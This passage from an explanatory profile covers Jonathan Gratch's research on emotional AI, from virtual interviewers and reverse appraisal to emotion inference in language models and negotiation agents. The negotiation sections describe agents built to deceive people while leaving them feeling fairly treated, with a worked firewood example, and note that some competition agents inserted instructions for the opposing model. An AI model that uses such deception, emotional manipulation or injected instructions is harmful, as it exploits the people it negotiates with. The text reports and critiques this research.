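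The interviewer had asked open questions, while the forms had asked yes-or-no questions with different wording. Lucas and her colleagues therefore ran a second study with 126 service members and veterans, using the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form too. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a smaller gap than before and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Among people with milder symptoms, the gap was larger and significant, with 0.53 symptoms reported to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. People with more severe symptoms reported about the same number to both.

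Lucas and her colleagues attribute the extra reports to rapport, since both methods were anonymous. But people always completed the anonymous form before the interview, so the form may have prompted them to remember more. They could also answer the interviewer at length. Without an independent diagnosis, the studies can't show that the extra reports were more accurate.

In his retrospective, Gratch says his group's most significant finding was that soldiers disclosed more to artificial interviewers than to human clinicians. He attributes this to a controlled study of military personnel with Lucas. That description fits the 2017 paper, but neither of the paper's studies included a human clinician. A WIRED article excerpted in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Virtual Therapists Help Veterans Open Up About PTSD* (2017) correctly described the comparison as one with health surveys, and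 said only that virtual interviewers "could prove to be even better than human therapists". Lucas and her colleagues cite a 2016 study by Pickard and others in which people were more comfortable disclosing to an automated interviewer than to a human one. That supports Gratch's general idea, but not his claim about soldiers.

### Working out what a partner wants

SimSensei's expressions were meant to encourage people to talk. In a game or negotiation, the other side's expressions can also help people guess what it will do next. After the group had studied trust and betrayal with a game adapted from the British television show *Golden Balls*, Gratch's doctoral student Celso de Melo developed a theory of how people make these guesses, called reverse appraisal. The observer applies appraisal theory backwards and infers a person's goals from an event and the emotion that person shows.

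*Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

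Forty people played 25 rounds against a virtual human named Ethan. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the player's previous move. For half the players, Ethan showed joy after both had cooperated and regret after exploiting the player. For the other half, the researchers swapped these two expressions. Players cooperated 45% of the time with the first version and 24% with the second, although both versions followed the same strategy.

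Suppose the player cooperates and Ethan defects, so Ethan gets 7 points and the player gets 2. Ethan then looks regretful. People feel regret when they dislike an outcome and blame themselves for it. Since 7 is the highest score in the game, the player can infer that Ethan cares about something besides its own points and will probably cooperate next time. If Ethan does, the player can cooperate too and get 5.

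Regret means something different after both players have cooperated. Ethan earned 5 points and could have earned 7 only by defecting, so its regret suggests that it wishes it had exploited the player. The player should therefore expect Ethan to defect next, in which case the player would earn 2 points by cooperating again and 4 by defecting.

In a second experiment, 926 people imagined playing one round and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Ethan was to cooperate in the next. Some saw Ethan's expression, while others read a description of how Ethan judged the outcome, such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it".

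| Outcome | Emotion | Face only | Text only | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Joy | 4.93 | 4.68 | 3.70 |
| Both cooperated | Regret | 2.90 | 2.44 | 3.98 |
| Ethan exploited the player | Joy | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.91 |
| Ethan exploited the player | Regret | 4.63 | 5.02 | 3.21 |

The text had much the same effect as the face, which is good evidence that people used the face to work out Ethan's view of the outcome. Joy after exploitation made no difference, perhaps because players already assumed that Ethan was pleased. In three further experiments, people reported what they believed Ethan thought of the outcome and whom it blamed, and their answers accounted for many of the effects on cooperation. For example, regret after exploitation made players more cooperative largely because they thought Ethan blamed itself.

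Three of the five experiments used imagined games, where people had nothing to lose by trusting Ethan. The regret expression was also ambiguous. When 29 people rated it without context, they gave it 4.0 out of 7 for regret and 3.6 for sadness, so the game probably helped players interpret it.

De Melo and his colleagues argued that their results ruled out emotional contagion, in which people catch a partner's feelings, as the explanation for many of the effects. But they hadn't measured the players' own feelings. Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues measured these in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2021), using a 20-round version of the game in which people believed they were playing another person online. The partner's expressions influenced how players said they felt far more than its moves did, though its moves strongly affected what players did. A partner that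 showed the right expressions could exploit people and still leave them feeling good about cooperating. Simple contagion can't easily explain this, because players' feelings depended on what the partner was smiling about. But the results do show that expressions can change people's feelings as well as their predictions.

*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, a 2025 follow-up by de Melo, Gratch and two others, turns reverse appraisal into a mathematical model. The model uses a partner's moves and expressions to estimate how much weight the partner gives to other people's rewards.

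### Exploiting a machine without guilt

People can expect a machine to cooperate without caring what happens to it. In *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, de Melo and Gratch (2015) reported that envy carries over to people's dealings with machines but guilt does not. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) focused on the lack of guilt in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*.

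In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), a separate group, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, reported the same pattern. People expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them, though only when cooperating less served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI agents.

This is compatible with reverse appraisal, which explains what a player expects a partner to do. Guilt affects how the player is willing to use that knowledge. Suppose Ethan's smile convinces a player that it will cooperate in the last round. The player can then earn 5 points by cooperating or 7 by defecting. Guilt might outweigh the extra 2 points with a human partner, but the player feels less of it toward a machine. A friendly expression could therefore make a machine easier to exploit. In earlier rounds, even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate, because Ethan copies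 the player's previous move.

### Faces and feelings

Reverse appraisal works even if the partner, like Ethan, feels nothing. Human expressions can also be a poor guide to feelings. Gratch traces this idea in his work to experiments with a version of the board game Battleship, which he developed with Jill Boberg. He says the experiments gave early insights that expressed emotion is often disconnected from underlying feelings, although the retrospective gives no figures for how often. He says this theme has become prominent in his more recent research. Two of his doctoral students, Jessie Hoegen and Su Lei, made reverse appraisal central to their dissertations.

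In 2020 Lei, Stefanov and Gratch analysed the faces of people playing the prisoner's dilemma with each other. They found the most intense expressions in the seven seconds after players learned the result of a round, as Angelika-Nikita and her colleagues note. This links expressions to particular events, but an expression's intensity doesn't reveal which emotion a person feels.

Software that only labels a smile as happiness therefore misses much of what the smile means. In de Melo's experiments, people needed to know what Ethan was smiling about before they could predict its next move. Averaging someone's expressions over a whole conversation loses the link between each expression and what prompted it. De Melo and his colleagues suggest that when a user smiles at something a machine has done, the machine should use the context to infer why, instead of treating the smile as a reward. Even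 then, it might be wrong about the feeling. A patient who smiles while telling SimSensei about months of bad sleep may only be trying to be polite.

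## What has he said about emotional AI and about agents that act for people?

In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the social effects of AI, named affective computing as its top concern. It recommended that regulators ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. Gratch responded in his 2021 overview of the field. He agreed that caution was warranted and that every application should rest on evidence, but he thought AI Now's evidence was too narrow. That evidence showed that machines can't tell which basic emotion a person feels from a picture of the face without context, but affect recognition also includes methods that use the voice, the heart rate or knowledge of the situation.

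That is a fair point about the science, but AI Now's recommendation covered only important decisions. A regulator could reasonably demand proof that a method works, whatever signal it measures, before an employer uses it to reject applicants. Gratch's standard supports a similar conclusion, since he singles out hiring and law enforcement as needing particular care.

He blames part of the problem on marketing. Amazon advertised that its Rekognition software could detect emotions such as happiness, and suggested using it to tell whether a film was funny. But in its technical documentation, Amazon explained that the software detects emotions that appear to be expressed on the face. The software therefore predicts how an onlooker would interpret the image, and a film viewer may be smiling out of politeness, surprise or even frustration. Such software can also fail at simpler tasks. In Gratch's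 laboratory, one program mistook a woman's name tag for her face, and a commercial face detector was much less accurate on Black faces.

Gratch is also concerned about emotional manipulation, which would remain a concern even if the software were more accurate. He thinks it may be wrong even when the purpose is good, and one of his examples is his own research with Lucas on getting people to disclose symptoms of mental illness. In 2019 he took part in the first panel that the main affective computing conference held on misuse of the technology. The Partnership on AI describes the panel as an attempt to increase discussion among technical researchers. The IEEE Computer Society later listed him and Picard among five guest editors of a journal issue on ethics.

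### Do emotional machines work?

In *These Aren't The Droids You Are Looking for*, Kappas and Gratch (2023) examined two beliefs behind much of the field: that emotional intelligence will make machines easier to interact with, and that researchers understand human emotional behaviour well enough to tell a machine what to do.

They especially doubt that researchers know enough. Psychologists usually test one effect at a time, such as whether smiling makes a person more likeable. A robot in a conversation needs an expression at every moment, and its designer can't work out from a finding about smiles and liking when the robot should smile or for how long. Designers often rely on stereotypes or intuition instead. They might make a surprised robot raise its eyebrows, although Rainer Reisenzein and others have found that surprised people rarely do.

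Kappas and Gratch argue that engineers still need theory even if they train a system on recordings of many interactions, because nobody can record all human behaviour in every context and theory helps them decide which situations to sample. Language models have probably weakened this argument for text, because companies train them on enormous amounts of writing that no psychologist selected. The argument remains stronger for faces, voices and posture in live conversation, where recordings are scarcer.

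The evidence that emotional machines improve interaction is also limited. Experiments with real robots take so much work that many have too few participants. Few people regularly spend time with a robot, so the results may reflect the novelty of the experience. Gratch warns on his website that human-like qualities can have unintended and disruptive consequences. SimSensei's users, for example, worried more about being judged when they thought a person was controlling the interviewer. According to his CV, the Army Research Laboratory gave him $1.4 million between 2014 and 2017 to develop a theory of when human-like traits help or harm.

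Kappas and Gratch distinguish machines that detect or display emotion from machines meant to have emotions of their own. They write that attempts to build "feeling machines" are rare and have not yet been very successful. They also advise being sceptical of claims that GPT-3, an early large language model, had spontaneously acquired social and emotional abilities.

In the Psychology of Technology Institute's 2019 *Interview with Jonathan Gratch*, Gratch said that emotional machines could affect how far "we see emotion as something uniquely human", and compared this with the way Darwin changed people's view of their place in nature. The 2023 review cites several studies suggesting that, as machines have become more intelligent, people have come to treat emotion as more central to being human. If so, a machine that seemed emotional would challenge a trait that people increasingly use to distinguish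 themselves from machines. Gratch does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction risk or on whether AI could be conscious.

### How language models infer emotion

Gratch's group has studied how language models infer emotion from descriptions of a situation, which provide context that face-reading software usually lacks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models short descriptions of emotional events. The people who wrote them had labelled each one with one of 13 emotions and rated it on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and who was responsible. The researchers analysed only the cases where the model chose the same emotion as the writer, at least 2,700 for each model.

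A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. Tak and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers from each layer to see where it could identify the emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers, the classifier's accuracy hardly improved after layer 10. Its accuracy on the other models also levelled off around the middle layers.

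A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the numbers. For example, they took some of the numbers Llama had computed for a story it labelled sad, copied them into Llama while it was processing a story it had labelled joyful, and checked whether its answer changed to sadness. Copying all of a layer's numbers had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onward it usually transferred the emotion. Copying only the output of the attention units, which gather information from earlier words, also transferred it, but mainly in layers 9 to 11.

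Their final experiment tested whether changing an appraisal would change the emotion. They found a direction in Llama's numbers that corresponded to each appraisal and removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals. They then altered the numbers at layer 9:

new numbers = old numbers + β × direction

Here β sets the strength of the change, and a negative β reverses it. Llama answered "anger" more often when the researchers strengthened the appraisal that someone else was responsible, and "guilt" more often when they weakened it. Strengthening the appraisal of pleasantness led to more answers of "joy" and "pride." Marsella and Gratch had written similar links between blame, anger and guilt into EMA by hand, whereas Llama had learned them in training.

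This is good evidence that Llama's answers depend partly on something like appraisals, but the researchers ran this experiment only on the smallest model. They also acknowledge that appraisals might accompany emotions in the model instead of causing them. Their method could give a chatbot a particular mood, and in the paper's ethics statement they warn about emotional manipulation by language models.

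In every experiment, the emotion belonged to the person in the description, so the results don't show that Llama has emotions. Llama needs some representation of guilt to answer that the person feels guilty, but it doesn't have to feel guilty itself. Changing the representation changed only its answer about that person. EMA came closer to giving an agent its own emotions because it evaluated events against the agent's goals, but that doesn't show that the agent felt anything.

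Later models can infer emotions about as well as human observers, and sometimes better. For *CAREBench* (2026), Sun, Gross and colleagues collected 1,000 accounts of real events from people who also explained and rated their own emotions. They had five observers judge each of 500 accounts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the writers' own ratings of appraisals and emotional intensity more closely than the observers did. The models were also better at naming negative emotions, though they tended to miss positive ones such as hope and gratitude.

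Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are weaker at explaining how a person appraised an event, though the best models did about as well as a human observer. Human judges chose Claude's explanation as the best 14.9% of the time and a human observer's 15.2% of the time, and they more often found Claude's consistent with the writer's own. Stronger evidence of the weakness is that most models predicted emotions less well after reading their own explanations. GPT-5.2's score for naming negative emotions, for example, fell from 0.63 to 0.53. A model may name the right emotion without usefully explaining why the person felt it.

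### Programming a machine to be selfish or fair

Gratch's first result on delegation, in which a machine decides or negotiates on a person's behalf, was more hopeful than his later warnings. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch studied social dilemmas, a class of situations that includes the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose each of four drivers can save two minutes by pushing into a junction, but delays each of the others by one minute. If all four do it, each saves two minutes but loses three.

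The researchers ran computerised experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Some made decisions moment by moment as drivers, while others programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance. Those who programmed a vehicle cooperated more than those who drove. The researchers argue that this is because programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. They found the same effect in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. Personal experience also influenced how people programmed their machines.

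Gratch told the Army Research Laboratory in *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) that the team had expected pre-programming to make people more selfish, not less. Earlier research on human intermediaries had suggested that people might become more selfish when acting through an AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), from a separate group, reported a similar benefit, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke.

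In *The power to harm* (2022), Gratch and Nathanael Fast, who studies power and technology at USC, argued that AI assistants can make unethical behaviour easier. They were concerned with assistants that interview job applicants, evaluate workers, set pay or negotiate, especially when users can choose the assistant's ethical values. Research on organisations shows that people who act through someone else can treat others worse while still believing they are acting ethically. They also receive less blame and expect less retaliation. The paper reviews studies in which people were similarly more willing to deceive when acting through AI. In *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023), Gratch added that people negotiating through an AI were more likely to tell it to use deception and emotional manipulation.

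These findings are compatible because instructing a machine can have opposite effects. Deciding in advance can make people more cooperative by weakening the pull of an immediate reward, but having a machine between them and the victim can also make them more selfish by weakening guilt and blame. In the driving experiments, people had to choose whether to cooperate. A manager, however, could tell an assistant to keep pay low without saying how, and the assistant might then mislead an applicant without the manager asking it to lie.

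Experiments by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, published in 2025, tested how much the instructions people give a machine affect honesty. In one task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. About 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, and 12% to 16% were when they gave it only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

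Writing explicit rules is the closest of these methods to programming a car, yet people who did it still cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves. The 2019 result therefore doesn't extend to honesty in general. This may be because a selfish driver harms other players, while a false die roll costs only whoever is paying the bonus. Honesty dropped much more when people set vague goals, which supports Gratch and Fast. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan described delegation as a buffer that lowers a person's moral accountability.

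The researchers also tried to stop language models from following requests to cheat. Scientific American reported that general reminders about fairness and integrity had at most a moderate effect. Forbidding a specific act, such as misreporting income, worked best. But a user who wants the model to cheat has no reason to add that instruction, so a developer would have to add it and anticipate each kind of cheating.

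### Teaching people to negotiate, and deceiving them

Gratch sees some of the clearest benefits and dangers of emotional AI in negotiation. In 2017 he contributed to *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, which predicted that automated negotiators would become indispensable in areas such as smart electricity grids. Companies now also use them to negotiate with people. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), agents made by the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers and close deals in days instead of weeks or months.

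In *The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators* (2021), Gratch described programs that spot novices' mistakes and simulate how people think during a negotiation. Developers can use these programs to teach people to negotiate or to influence the deals those people get.

His group built several systems for teaching. The Conflict Resolution Agent is a virtual human that negotiates aloud, and the team gave it about 5,000 utterances taken from real people, according to USC Viterbi Magazine's *Let's Make a (Virtual) Deal*. His student Johnathan Mell built IAGO, a simpler web-based system that people use through menus, and the team opened it to other researchers through a competition. In *Towards An Autonomous Agent that Provides Automated Feedback on Students' Negotiation Skills*, Johnson, Gratch and DeVault proposed such agents as a cheaper alternative to courses.

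To give useful feedback, the program has to work out what a student did wrong. Roediger, Lucas and Gratch argued that it could do this with opponent modelling, which uses someone's offers and words to estimate how much they value each issue. For example, if a student badly wants firewood but makes offers that suggest food matters just as much, a program could detect the mismatch and advise the student to make the priority clearer.

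An agent can also exploit this kind of ambiguity. In the 2021 overview, Gratch reports that he and two students used reverse appraisal to help agents lie in negotiations, exploiting people while convincing them that they had been treated fairly. Suppose an agent and a camper are dividing three packages of firewood and three of food. The camper values every package at 2 points. The agent values firewood at 3 and food at 1, but claims to value them equally. It keeps the firewood and looks disappointed when it gives up all the food. The camper thinks each side got 6 points, but the agent got 9. Had the camper known the truth, they could have held out for one package of firewood as well, which would have given them 8 points and the agent 6.

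People's willingness to have an agent deceive for them also depends on their own experience of negotiating. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) developed a questionnaire about tactics such as lying, withholding information and emotional manipulation. The answers could also be used to limit what a person's agent was allowed to do. Across three studies, the researchers found that past experience influenced which tactics people endorsed, and that a particular kind of bad experience with an agent could increase support for deception. A harsh automated negotiator could therefore make its human opponents more willing to use deceptive agents later. The effect of experience also complicates the comparison between acting directly and through a machine, because people may bring very different experiences to both.

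In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 was the best language model at many negotiation tasks but had trouble making subjective judgements and strategically good replies. Gratch's group responded with ASTRA (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to interpret the other side's behaviour, calculate possible counteroffers with a mathematical solver, and choose among them partly by how likely the other side is to accept. It can also coach people by recommending offers.

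A negotiator that demands too much may end up with no deal. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), Chawla, Wu and colleagues, including Gratch, found that agents trained by negotiating against a simulated partner failed to learn the value of compromise. The agent that did best with people was selfish but also tried to keep its partner from walking away.

A much larger competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a similar result. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Warm agents did better on every main measure. Dominant agents were good at claiming value, but MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (2026) notes that aggressive agents were also more likely to reach an impasse. Some agents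 succeeded in other ways, such as hiding information or putting instructions for the opposing model in their messages.

Warmth was associated with success in the competition, but this could be partly because skilled participants tended to write warm agents. The result also doesn't show that warm agents were honest, since the agent that looks disappointed about giving up food is pleasant to deal with too.

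People may be harder for an AI agent to win over than other AI agents, since people tend to cooperate less with machines than with one another. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, language-model agents overcame this reluctance when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A company therefore has a commercial reason to make its negotiator fair. But if Gratch's agents could exploit people and still leave them feeling fairly treated, a company might get the same benefit from a negotiator that only seems fair.
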